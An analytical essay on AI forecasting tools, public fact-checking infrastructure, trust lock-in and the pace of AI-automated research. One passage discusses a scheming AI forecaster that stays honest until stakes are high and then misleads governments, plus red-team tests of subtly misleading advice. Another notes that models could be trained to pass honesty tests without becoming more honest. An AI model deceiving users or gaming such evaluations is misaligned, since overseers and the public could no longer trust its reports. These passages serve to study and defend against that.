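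Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. In *Not So Fast*, it points out that the superforecasters' results date from 2024, when they worked largely alone, whereas they normally work in teams and update their forecasts. It also suspects that AI systems mostly repeat market prices. *The copier line* gives this some support, finding that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they were shown and none demonstrably did better. This matters for the short-timeline case because many of the questions inside an AI company will be confidential, so there will be no market price to copy.

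AI forecasting does best when data is plentiful and the question is familiar. The journalist Jeff John Roberts (2026) found in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* that a start-up's system beat analysts' estimates of company earnings in 40 of 50 cases. Companies report earnings every quarter in a standard format, and years of past reports are available.

### Questions with no precedent

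Decisions during a takeoff would have no close precedent, which is a bigger problem for forecasting than how long the questions take to resolve. Finnveden expects developers to be able to learn which methods work for forecasts up to a year ahead, because enough of those forecasts will resolve, but they would have no results to train on for more distant ones. If the whole takeoff lasts 6 to 12 months, many of the questions it raises would resolve soon enough.

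Many of them would also be conditional questions. A company might ask what its rivals would do if it paused development, and what they would do if it didn't. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

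Even an accurate conditional forecast can lead to a bad decision. Suppose companies pause mainly when their tests find something alarming. Accidents could then be more common after a pause, even if every pause made an accident less likely. One remedy is to hold other factors fixed, which for ten yes-or-no factors means forecasting 1,024 combinations. This is impractical for a person but takes an AI little compute. The institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv* to test how well AI handles such questions, because researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

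Forecasts of AI progress are particularly weak. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated its speed every year. His example is that in summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, by the end of the year. Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies forecast the preceding 18 months much better than superforecasters did, and were only slightly too optimistic. So some of the people these tools are meant to help can probably predict AI progress better than the tools can.

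Company leaders might learn more from forecasts about politics, such as how Congress or Beijing would react to an announcement. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that politics will increasingly determine what happens with AI, and that people who predicted the technology well have a worse record on politics. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, most of the technical predictions held up but most of the political ones didn't. AI forecasters have also been tested on elections and international conflicts. A company that knew its own technology well but misjudged governments would be a good customer for such forecasts.

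Alexander asked two AI systems how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. People in his movement had put a great deal of money and effort into such a treaty, and he admits to an "uh oh" moment. He kept his view, though, because he thought the question was outside the range in which AI superforecasters are reliable. He may well be right, but a company executive could say the same about nearly every important forecast during a takeoff.

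### Will organisations use them in time?

Good forecasts have been available for years without changing many decisions. Human superforecasters are accurate, but a client has to find them, agree on the exact wording of the question, wait weeks, and then persuade colleagues that the answer is meaningful. Alexander says only a few institutions do this, and only for a few very important questions. Prediction markets are easier to consult, yet *The near term potential of AI forecasting* puts their impact at close to zero. It argues that a forecast has to be prominent and come with reasoning that is very hard to reject to change the mind of someone who has staked their reputation on a position.

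Governments have also been slow to adopt AI for this kind of work. Balakrishnan and colleagues reported in 2025 that US and British intelligence agencies used some AI tools for specific purposes, but not on a large scale. They recommended that the two countries first build shared data standards, then a collection of models to assist analysts, and finally a single platform that simulates how conflicts start. They expected this to be expensive, slow and politically sensitive. Such a programme seems unlikely to be finished before a takeoff in 2027.

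Even AI companies have had difficulty adopting AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news, summarises an Ars Technica report that Meta abandoned a plan to go "AI-native", which included cutting some teams by 60%. It also summarises a study in which AI coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people couldn't review the code quickly enough. Meta's experience is weak evidence about forecasting tools, since replacing a team is much harder than reading a forecast. The review bottleneck is more relevant, because a system that produced hundreds of scenarios a day would overwhelm an executive who had time to read two.

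Finnveden still expects AI forecasting to spread more easily than human forecasting did. He guesses that good forecasting habits are useful, but not enough to let people who have them outcompete experienced professionals in their own field. The habits could therefore spread only as fast as existing professions changed their culture. AI developers already measure performance with numbers, so they don't need to be persuaded to score a system's probabilities. As AI gains other advantages over human experts, organisations will also have stronger reasons to switch to it, and they will get its forecasting when they do.

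Alexander adds that people who think "11%" sounds falsely precise from a human may accept it from a machine. He also says AI forecasters are standardised products that can earn a reputation, whereas a client who hires superforecasters has to explain who they are. But he doubts politicians will listen, since they already adopt policies that no honest expert supports.

There are some early signs of institutional use. Bright Line Watch, which monitors the state of American democracy, now publishes forecasts from three AI companies alongside those of experts in its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales*. But publishing a forecast is much easier than letting it change a decision.

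Finnveden's reply is more convincing about whether adoption will happen than about when. He says the incentives will "eventually" be strong, but someone who expects automated AI research in 2027 has perhaps a year. The best hope for a builder with short timelines is that a small audience needs less persuading than a whole profession. Forethought points out that an organisation adopts a tool only if some person or group inside it will risk their reputation on it. A builder who is targeting a few AI companies and government offices could look for those people one at a time. An adviser who can try the service for $8 doesn't need to wait for a new procurement programme, unless the question is too sensitive to send to an outside company.

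### Overconfidence and unequal access

If the tools are successfully adopted, people might trust them too much. Forethought proposes tracking and publishing where each system does well and badly, and having it warn users about questions on which its record is weak. Developers can also correct for habitual overconfidence by adjusting new forecasts based on past errors. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that this improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. (The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, and the best systems score around 0.1.) But all of these methods rely on questions that have already resolved, so they help least with the unprecedented decisions of a takeoff.

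An untrustworthy AI forecaster might also mislead its users on purpose. Finnveden suggests having one group make an AI's advice as subtly misleading as possible, to test whether the people receiving it notice. If the recipients make terrible forecasts, developers should assume that a scheming AI could mislead a government in the same way. A good record of forecasting Tesla deliveries wouldn't rule out scheming, because a scheming AI could be honest until the stakes were high.

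The other main worry is unequal access. Forethought fears that if forecasts keep improving as users spend more on computing power, the richest actors could use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else. So far, spending has been low. In Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, the makers of the top 15 prize-winning bots spent about $1.40 per question, compared with $0.50 in the bottom half. In its *FutureEval Spring Results*, seven of the ten best bots came from hobbyists.

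During a takeoff, however, the important advantage might be access to a company's internal models. Harford is already uneasy about highly accurate forecasts from systems that the world's most powerful companies control, because people who predict events often also want to shape them. Finnveden thinks it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful epistemic tools at about the same time, so that they can keep each other in check. A builder who took this seriously would offer the service to both the government and the opposition in a legislature, and would be wary of giving one AI company exclusive use of it, even if that company was the quickest to adopt it.

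## The case for public knowledge infrastructure

Another way to keep powerful people in check is to help everyone else judge what they say. In December 2025 Forethought published designs for five tools that could do this, and justified them by comparing two kinds of society. In a high-honesty society, people expect public statements to be true and look into those that seem false, so liars rarely benefit. In a low-honesty society, lying is normal and carries little penalty, so most people end up with a distorted picture of the world. Both states tend to sustain themselves, much as high and low levels of corruption do.

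Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changing how people speak, rather than from helping individual readers. A chief executive who expects customers and legislators to see a list of her broken promises has a reason to make fewer promises she won't keep. In a more honest society it would also be harder to gain power by manipulating the public, and easier to notice which companies were risking a catastrophe.

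This takes time, because speakers have little reason to change until much of their audience uses the tools. The delay makes Forethought's case far more attractive to people who expect long timelines, though Forethought doesn't say that its case depends on them. If transformative AI arrives in 2038, Ord's median, a reliability record in wide public use from 2030 could inform two US presidential elections and years of smaller decisions before then.

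### How the five tools would work

"Community notes for everything" would extend X's existing system, in which volunteers write short notes about misleading posts. A note becomes public only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. In Forethought's version, AI would write notes for pages across the web. A second model would predict whether a page's readers would find a note helpful, so that the note could appear before they had voted. Their votes would then be used to correct the model. Forethought guesses that a note on a tweet would cost between 1 and 10 cents. For a post with 10,000 readers, that is at most a thousandth of a cent per reader.

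Rhetoric highlighting deals with subtler problems, such as loaded language, selective quotation and citations that don't support the claim. The system splits a text into claims, fetches the relevant passages from the works it cites, and underlines the most serious problems, with a one-line explanation of each. Writers could run the same check before publishing. Running it for one reader at a time is expensive. In Forethought's example, someone reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences per page and five language model calls per sentence. At 1,000 tokens a call, that comes to 3 million tokens an hour, which would cost at least $1 and perhaps hundreds of dollars. The tool makes more sense for texts that are widely read or very important.

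A reliability record collects a public figure's past statements and sorts them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model then checks the claims against primary sources, the predictions against what happened, and the promises against what the person did. Forethought puts the cost at between a few cents and hundreds of dollars per person. The harder problems are vague statements, which the system might score by averaging over plausible meanings, and people who protect their records by saying only boring things or deleting predictions that went wrong. Whoever runs the record may also face lawsuits.

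Epistemic virtue evals test how honest and careful AI models are. In a "flip test", the tester changes only which company or ideology a scenario favours and checks whether the model's answer changes. A model fails if it favours its own developer. Other tests measure flattery and calibration, or check whether a careful reader could take any of the model's sentences to mean something false. In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden suggests also testing people. If they answer questions about a topic less accurately after discussing related topics with a model, the model may be systematically misleading them.

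Provenance tracing would let a reader click on a claim and follow it back through each citation to the original data, with a reliability score for every link. The software would also look for circular citations, where two sources rely on each other. Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle, but it warns that errors could accumulate when one model's output feeds into the next. If the software judged each link correctly 95% of the time, it would judge all ten links in a chain correctly only about 60% of the time.

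### A shared store of evidence

All of these tools need information about who said what and on what evidence, and it would be wasteful for each to work it out separately. Goldhaber and Sourbut propose a shared store of this information in *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*. They worked together at the Future of Life Foundation (FLF), which supports new projects in this field, but wrote the proposal in a personal capacity.

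The store has three layers. The ingestion layer holds documents and observations, with details of who produced them. The structure layer links each claim to its supporting evidence and counterarguments. The assessment layer helps people decide what to believe. Goldhaber and Sourbut want to leave assessment to individual readers and applications, because people weigh evidence differently and may distrust a system that imposes one set of rules.

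Suppose a journalist's AI assistant spends an hour tracing a claim about eggs and heart disease back to the original trials. Today the result probably stays in one chat window. In the commons, the assistant would save the links it found in a shared format, and the next person to investigate eggs could start from there. The commons becomes more useful as more people add to it, so ten years of use could be worth far more than ten times as much as one year.

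Goldhaber and Sourbut think distribution and uptake may be the biggest challenge, and mention a long list of similar projects that were overambitious and achieved very little. They expect chatbots, encyclopedia editors and Community Notes writers to draw on the layers, and don't expect many people to use them directly.

FLF made one of the first attempts at parts of this in 2026, when it ran a competition for AI methods of building such knowledge bases. The competition used three test cases: the origins of COVID-19, the risk of the Large Hadron Collider creating black holes, and whether eggs are good for you. On 1 October FLF announced more than $200,000 in awards. The COVID case suggests a limit on what the commons could do. After a $100,000 public debate on the origins of COVID-19, six independent statistical analyses of the same evidence gave results spanning 23 orders of magnitude. A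 shared record could show which assumptions caused the differences, but readers would still have to choose between those assumptions.

FLF had earlier run a fellowship on AI for human reasoning. According to its announcement, the fellowship was to last 12 weeks between July and October 2025, with stipends of $25,000 to $50,000. Someone from the foundation later wrote in Forethought's newsletter that several fellows' projects were continuing, in several cases with FLF's support, and that the foundation hadn't decided whether to run more fellowships. That is a reasonable result for a short programme, but still far from a tool that the public uses.

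### What Community Notes has achieved

Community Notes is the only one of these ideas that researchers have been able to study on a large scale. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) is typical of the favourable results. It compared how posts spread before and after a note appeared, relative to a control group. In updated figures from the University of Giessen, which cover 431 million reposts, a note reduced a post's later spread by 61.2% on average and made its author 94.3% more likely to delete it.

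The University of Rochester describes a natural experiment that found a smaller effect. X shows a note publicly only if its score is above a threshold, so researchers compared posts whose notes were very similar but scored just above or just below it. In a sample of 264,600 posts, authors were 32% more likely to delete a post if its note was public. This comparison reduces the risk of mistaking the effect of a post being obviously false for the effect of its note, but the result applies mainly to notes that only just qualify.

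Other results are less encouraging. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports that one research team found a 61% reduction in spread in one analysis and no effect on engagement in another. Timing could explain much of the difference. If a post gets 80% of its reposts before the note appears, cutting the rest by 61% reduces the total by only 12%. The 2024 paper estimates that if every note had appeared two hours after the post, total reposts would have fallen by 53.1%.

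Notes can also backfire. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) reports that they prompt angrier replies and can bring the offending account more followers. ISD analysed more than a year of data from X and found that the system was often slow and struggled with polarising content. That is a serious weakness if the goal is to help the public with contested decisions about AI.

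AI could write notes faster than volunteers do. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested this by running their own AI writer on X for three months from November 2025. One model searched the web and X for evidence, and another decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. They used 108,169 ratings to compare the 1,614 notes the system published with 1,332 human-written notes from the same set of posts.

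| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Share that became public | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Average helpfulness score among people who rated every note on a post | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Critical ratings that called the note unnecessary | 36.6% | 25.7% |

Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was similar among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones, which is weak evidence of appeal across the political spectrum. The AI notes did best on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful. Their typical mistake was to correct a joke or an opinion as if it were a factual claim.

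Fewer AI notes than human notes became public, largely because the AI notes came later. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, whereas a human could write a note immediately. On posts that had both kinds, 66% of the human notes came first. Late notes get fewer ratings, and X's algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. So AI didn't solve the problem of lateness in this trial because X's rules delayed it.

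### How long each tool would take

The spread of Community Notes gives a rough idea of how slowly platforms adopt such tools. X, then called Twitter, began its programme in early 2021. According to ISD, YouTube followed with a pilot in June 2024 and Meta launched its version in April 2025. Meta therefore took more than four years to adopt the idea, even though the programme was public and X had shown that it could work.

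Nobody has published estimates for all of these tools, so the times below are guesses. They assume that a competent team starts in December 2026 and that AI speeds up programming much more than it speeds up negotiations or the growth of trust.

| Tool | What has to happen, in order | Time until it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI models | Write a test; run it on public models; publish the results; get developers or journalists to care | 3–12 months |
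| Rhetoric highlighting | Make the flags accurate; win over editors and reviewers; cut the cost; get into browsers | 1 year for specialists, 3–5 for the public |
| Context notes beyond X | Predict readers' ratings; reach agreements with platforms or browser makers; recruit raters with varied politics; earn trust | 2–5 years |
| Reliability records | Collect and grade statements; publish the method; survive complaints and lawsuits; build an audience; wait for speakers to react | 3–5 years |
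| Provenance tracing | Extract claims reliably; agree on a data format; index a large body of work; persuade other tools to use it | 3–7 years |
| Knowledge commons | All the steps for provenance tracing; attract contributors; set up ways to handle errors and bad faith | 5–10 years |

The later steps are the least certain, and a popular chatbot could shorten several of them. If its maker built provenance tracing into every answer, hundreds of millions of people might have it within months. But an outside team can only encourage the company to do this and has no control over when it happens.

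### Too late for a fast takeoff

An obvious objection is that most of these tools won't be ready in time. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If takeoff then lasts 6 to 12 months, the window Stuhlmüller worries about, it could end before many people use a reliability record and before contributors to the commons agree on data formats.

The case for public knowledge infrastructure also depends on who needs to reason well. In a separate essay on how AI could make public reasoning better or worse, Forethought leaves open whether good outcomes require improving everyone's reasoning or only that of the clearest thinkers. The case is stronger if voters, journalists, courts and legislators have a say, which is more likely in a slow takeoff.

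One reply is that some of this infrastructure can be built quickly. Tests of AI models could be ready before takeoff even if it came in 2027, and they work by influencing a handful of developers, so the public doesn't have to adopt anything. In his October 2025 talk, Stuhlmüller of Elicit was surprised that so few of these tests existed. He didn't know of any public dashboard showing how sycophantic each model was and whether it was improving. Developers tend to improve what they can measure, and a company wouldn't want its model ranked as the most biased towards its maker. The risk is that developers train their models to pass the published test without making them more honest, so Forethought suggests varying the methods.

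Pieces of the slower tools are useful by themselves. A button that checks whether a cited paper supports a sentence would help a journalist next month, without a shared standard or an agreement with a platform. X could also let AI note writers see posts earlier, which might get notes out while posts are still spreading but would probably also produce more unnecessary notes. Even among posts that users had already flagged, Li and Bakker's system rejected 29% because readers were unlikely to see them as misleading.

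These replies justify only part of the programme. They don't justify starting the knowledge commons in 2026 if takeoff comes in 2027, unless early work on it affects which tools people trust later.

### Trust lock-in

That possibility is the strongest reason for someone with short timelines to care about public tools. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes a feedback loop in which people use tools they trust and come to trust tools that many others use. This loop is usually harmless, but it becomes trust lock-in when an early tool keeps undeserved trust because people already rely on it.

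Someone with a political agenda might build a fact-checker that appears neutral but quietly favours their side. Forethought thinks it is perhaps more likely that a mediocre product will reach users first, and that its developer will have a commercial incentive to make it praise itself and disparage its rivals. Users who rely on a tool to tell them what is trustworthy may well ask it about its competitors.

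Under lock-in, people may keep using a tool long after it stops being useful, and it then does harm by keeping them from something better. A bad fact-checker that wins the public's trust in 2027 could still have it in 2035. It would also stay trusted throughout a takeoff in 2028, when nobody would have time to build up an alternative.

Forethought sees misinformation tracking as the central case and expects automation to make the problem more urgent. Building a good fact-checker currently takes editorial judgement and expert knowledge, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. Once AI can do most of the development, the main requirement will be computing power, which irresponsible organisations can buy just as easily, so responsible ones may soon lose their advantage.

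Lock-in could also be a reason to wait, since a hurried team might build the mediocre tool that everyone gets stuck with. Forethought replies that some tool will get the first-mover advantage anyway, and that it would be bad if the people most worried about lock-in held back. This is persuasive only if the early version those people build is better than whatever would otherwise win. If it isn't, it may keep users from switching to their own improved version later.

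It is hard to say how likely lock-in is, because nobody has yet observed it in AI tools of this kind. There is some evidence that a few early producers can quickly dominate. In December 2025, Forethought described AI-written notes on X as only a few months old, and Li and Bakker cite a report from the following May that eight AI bots were writing half of all notes. But readers of those notes trust X's rating system more than any particular bot, and raters can still reject a bad bot's notes. A chatbot that answers questions privately has no such check, so lock-in seems more likely for chatbots.

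An early team can reduce the danger by making its tool easy to inspect and replace. Forethought recommends open systems with an audit trail, so that people who disagree about whether to trust a tool can check how it reached its answers. Organisations with good incentives but little money could also test other people's tools, which may be cheaper than building their own. Testing is quick enough for a short timeline and still helps if the timeline turns out to be long.

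### Good and bad habits that reinforce themselves

The point about trust in one tool is part of a larger argument about path dependence, the idea that early conditions can determine what happens much later. Finnveden argues in his 2024 essay that people often choose the truth when they can clearly see which option is true, but that people who reason badly are also bad at recognising better methods. Good reasoning therefore helps people find better tools, while those who reason badly are more likely to keep the ones they have.

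AI could strengthen both tendencies. Inaccurate AI-written text can end up in the training data for the next models. Finnveden, in *Project ideas*, also imagines people asking their AI assistants to shield them from views they find reprehensible. If some of those views are correct, these people may never find out. In *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, which he labels speculative fiction, Gooen (2025) similarly fears that AI will help people keep false beliefs indefinitely.

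Some forces work against these feedback loops. When public information gets worse, people become suspicious and invent new ways to check it, and a propagandist needs willing helpers. Forethought accepts that these forces limit the loops but thinks AI will weaken them, because automated propaganda needs fewer helpers and may change faster than people can adapt. The argument is plausible but rests mostly on historical examples, such as the Scientific Revolution and cults, and it would be just as easy to list societies that fell between these extremes. Finnveden himself considers the case for path dependence less solid than the case that AI will greatly affect what people believe.

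His point about reputation is less speculative. Trust can take a long time to earn, so an institution that wants the public to rely on it many years from now may need to start its track record today, which gives people with long timelines a reason to act. A reliability record that starts in 2027 will have ten years of graded predictions by 2037, and a better-funded rival that starts in 2035 can't buy that history. The rival could use AI to grade old statements, but it couldn't show it had been fair at the time.

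Starting early also lets people agree on a method before they know whom it will favour. Finnveden thinks this is easier than winning them over afterwards, so he suggests a non-partisan government agency that uses AI to advise on policy, modelled on the Congressional Budget Office. The US set up that office in the 1970s so that Congress would depend less on the president's staff for information.

It may already be rather late to get advance agreement on public fact-checking. One reader of Forethought's newsletter worries that, however fair an AI model is, half the intended audience will see it as biased to the left and the other half as biased to the right. He would consider building a separate model with completely public training data. The muted response of right-leaning raters to Li and Bakker's notes suggests that the two sides are not equally enthusiastic to begin with. A team planning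 a reliability record would do well to publish its grading rules and get people from opposing parties to endorse them before it releases any scores.

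## The case for preparing now and letting AI build the tools later

An AI system may soon be able to write the software for a reliability record in a few days, but getting political opponents to endorse the record's grading rules will probably take as long as it does now. Some people who expect AI to automate most research and programming therefore think that today's effort should go to whatever AI won't speed up, and that AI can do most of the building later.

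Finnveden made an early version of the argument in his August 2024 essay for Forethought. He and Owen Cotton-Barratt developed it further in *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026), also for Forethought.

### Work that lasts

In 2024, Finnveden wanted projects that neither more computing power nor richer competitors would soon make irrelevant. The worry about computing power comes from AI researchers' "bitter lesson" that general methods that use computing power tend to overtake methods that rely on human knowledge. For example, a programmer might build a forecasting system that always looks up how often similar events have happened, then reads the news, then gives a probability. Finnveden expects future systems to decide when to do each step, so the work of programming a fixed sequence would be wasted. A method for generating training data is more likely to stay useful, because it produces more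 data as computing power gets cheaper.

A small team can add little when it competes with AI companies to build the same thing. Every AI company, for instance, wants agents that can work on long tasks and use websites designed for people, and those abilities would also make the agents better analysts. Finnveden thinks short-lived projects still have some value, partly because the people who work on them learn skills that help them improve later models faster.

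Under these criteria, people still had plenty of software to write. The 2026 article leaves them less, because it predicts that AI will do a growing share of the development.

### When AI does the building

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden think that in about 2024 the main obstacle to building these tools was the quality of the underlying models. By 2026 they thought many useful tools could probably run on existing models, and that the main thing missing was the human effort to build them. Once AI can supply that effort, anyone with enough computing power could build a strong tool quickly. They would use the computing power to run AI researchers, do experiments and perhaps train specialised models.

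Getting people to use and trust the tools would then be a larger part of the problem, and so would ground truth, a way to check whether a tool's answers are right. Coding agents are good partly because developers can run a program and see if it works. No similar test shows whether an explanation has clarified a concept or merely satisfied the reader. The authors expect most tools to become fairly useful without solving this, because the underlying models generally have sensible judgement. The lack of ground truth becomes a problem when someone tries to make a tool excellent.

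Human experts can fill the gap, but their work takes up a larger share of a project's time as AI speeds up the rest. Suppose a tool takes ten weeks to build, including one week in which experts grade its answers. If AI does the other nine weeks' work 30 times faster, the whole project takes 1.3 weeks, and grading accounts for 77% of that.

Someone choosing a project now therefore has to check that a team with AI researchers couldn't do the same thing in a week in 2028. Software for generating forecasting questions meets the 2024 criteria but probably fails this test. A year of forecasts by people and machines would pass, because forecasts have to be made before the events happen.

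### What to collect now

Finnveden's most specific plans are for forecasting. One AI system would read the news and write questions with clear rules for settling them, such as whether a union will accept a pay offer by 15 January. Other systems would give probabilities, and after the date passed, another would read the reports and record the answer. A system that wrote 1,000 usable questions a day would have 365,000 after a year, compared with 297 in Metaculus's spring tournament. But the recorded answers would have to be reliable. If a random 5% of them were wrong, a forecaster trained on them would learn to say 94% for events that happen 99% of the time.

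In 2024, Finnveden's main concern was that models might not yet be good enough to generate forecasting questions easily. The concern now is that another team might not add much, because ForecastBench already generates half its questions automatically and several start-ups have a commercial reason to do the same. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden accept that investors are probably already interested in forecasting. They suggest investing instead in data infrastructure, such as language models trained only on data from before a strict cut-off date.

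Such a model would let researchers test long-range forecasts without waiting. A model that had read nothing written after 2019 could make forecasts for 2024, and researchers could score them the same day. To score a five-year forecast made today, they would have to wait until December 2031. Asking an ordinary model to ignore what it knows is a poor substitute, as the experiment Metaculus cited showed.

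The hard part is finding out when a text was written. A news site may update an old article in a way that reveals what happened next. Finnveden suggests checking whether the text appears in old copies of the web, reading the page's metadata, or having an AI model guess. Dating an article too late only leaves the model with one less article to read, but dating a 2021 article to 2018 may reveal the answers. One team avoided the problem by using only a few websites with reliable dates, which meant giving up most of the web.

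An AI company could also train a model on all its data in chronological order and save a copy after each year's data. A single training run would then produce a series of models with different cut-offs. Finnveden didn't know whether this would make the final model worse. Developers usually mix old and new data, and sometimes train a model on the same text more than once. Under date order, they would have to finish all the repeats for 2018 before starting on 2019, and the model might learn more if the repeats were spread out. The company would have to commit to date order before an expensive run began, so it would need to run small trials well in advance.

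Recording researchers' discussions, as Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden suggest, would save material that is otherwise lost. A finished report on export controls, for example, leaves out the arguments its authors abandoned and the moment one of them changed her mind. Both could help an AI system learn to do similar research.

Experiments on people are hard to postpone as well. Finnveden wants to know which kinds of AI argument lead people towards the truth and which mislead them. Researchers can test a model with an old training cut-off on past events, but people remember how those events turned out. An experiment on how well AI helps people make one-year forecasts therefore takes at least a year.

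Some evidence suggests that better data is worth the effort. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. But they tested the models on relatively easy questions, and many of the newer datasets were better because of improved methods for collecting and filtering web pages. AI can probably learn to do that, so the result is a weaker argument for building datasets now if somebody could assemble them just as well in 2028.

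Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden also recommend inventing ways for AI to generate its own training data through self-play. They think there is some chance that models will be able to improve a lot from the right self-play method before they can invent it themselves. They also want systems that outsiders can audit, mainly to prevent trust lock-in. A tool's builders can start logging how it reaches each answer on the first day. If they wait until millions of people rely on the tool, the log won't explain its earlier answers.

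### How much of AI research is automated?

The argument assumes that AI will soon do much of the work of developing AI tools. The best evidence for this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which led several forecasters to shorten their timelines. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks reviewing performance data, staffing figures and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

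The size of the acceleration is much less certain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and AI may be much less help in building a tool whose answers nobody can check.

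Faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI is doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR also thinks factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025.

If AI assistance is the main cause now, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (She works at METR but wasn't involved in the report.) AI capabilities depend on both training compute and the efficiency of algorithms. If only algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve roughly 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power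 for experiments. Cotra assumes these are about equally important, so researchers' work has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about 4 to 9 times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her rough estimate to 10 times.

That would be a remarkable change within a few months. Earlier in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI was making research engineering about 1.6 times faster at OpenAI and Anthropic. Engineering is only part of research, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is so large that one of them looks doubtful.

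Even by Cotra's estimate, AI isn't yet running the research by itself. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Better measurements may not settle the matter soon, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR is finding these abilities harder to measure, even in public models.

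The case for preparing now doesn't depend on full automation. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden say their basic points also hold if AI only makes human researchers much more productive. Full automation matters more for how long people would then have to build and adopt the tools.

### Could better software keep progress accelerating?

If AI did all the research on AI software, progress might get faster and faster even without new chips. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that in many models it depends on a number called *r*:

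*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of inputs to AI research

If *r* is 1.2, doubling the research effort makes algorithms about 2.3 times as efficient. The same chips can then run 2.3 times as many AI researchers, which is more than enough to produce the next improvement, so progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.7, doubling the effort makes algorithms only 1.6 times as efficient, and progress slows. In the simulations Davidson shows, progress rises steeply within 5 to 8 months of automation when *r* is above 1.

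Critics argue that past estimates of *r* are too high. Some algorithms are much more useful in large training runs than in small ones, and companies have kept increasing the size of their runs. Part of the apparent improvement in algorithms therefore comes from using them with more computing power, which wouldn't grow nearly as fast during a software explosion.

Davidson agrees but thinks the effect is small. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a new model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the previous year's algorithms would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> to match it. The new algorithms therefore seem about 3.3 times as efficient, but the gain is only 2.5 times when the company tests both at the previous year's scale. That correction would reduce *r* by about a quarter, enough to bring an estimate of 1.2 below the threshold. Davidson argues that the real correction should be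 smaller, because companies probably measure progress every few months and computing power grows less in that time. He asks companies to publish the data needed to check.

The supply of computing power for experiments could be a more serious limit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × R&D compute<sup>0.45</sup>

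Under this formula, a company that wanted to double its software progress with the same computing power would need 3.5 times as much labour. If it also doubled its computing power for research, it would need only twice as much labour. Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers became more productive would have good reason to give them more computing power. His estimate of AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below half because he allows for this. The formula also implies that adding labour alone brings diminishing gains, so a hundred times as much labour with the same computing power would make progress only about 13 times faster.

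*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) supports both sides. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his post, he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number. So progress may not depend on ever larger training runs. But he calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

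METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the possible bottlenecks. This is probably the most important gap in the public evidence, because the length of takeoff depends heavily on how soon experiments start to limit progress.

### Who would have computing power to spare?

If research needs a lot of computing power, epistemic tools will have to compete for it. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden recommend building support among AI companies, governments and large philanthropic funders, who may not see these tools as a priority yet. They also want to help these groups get better at judging which tools are worth building.

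Competition for computing power could be tough. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an illustrative AI company that uses 64% of its computing power to make its models more capable, 19% to serve customers and only 4% for all other research, including safety.

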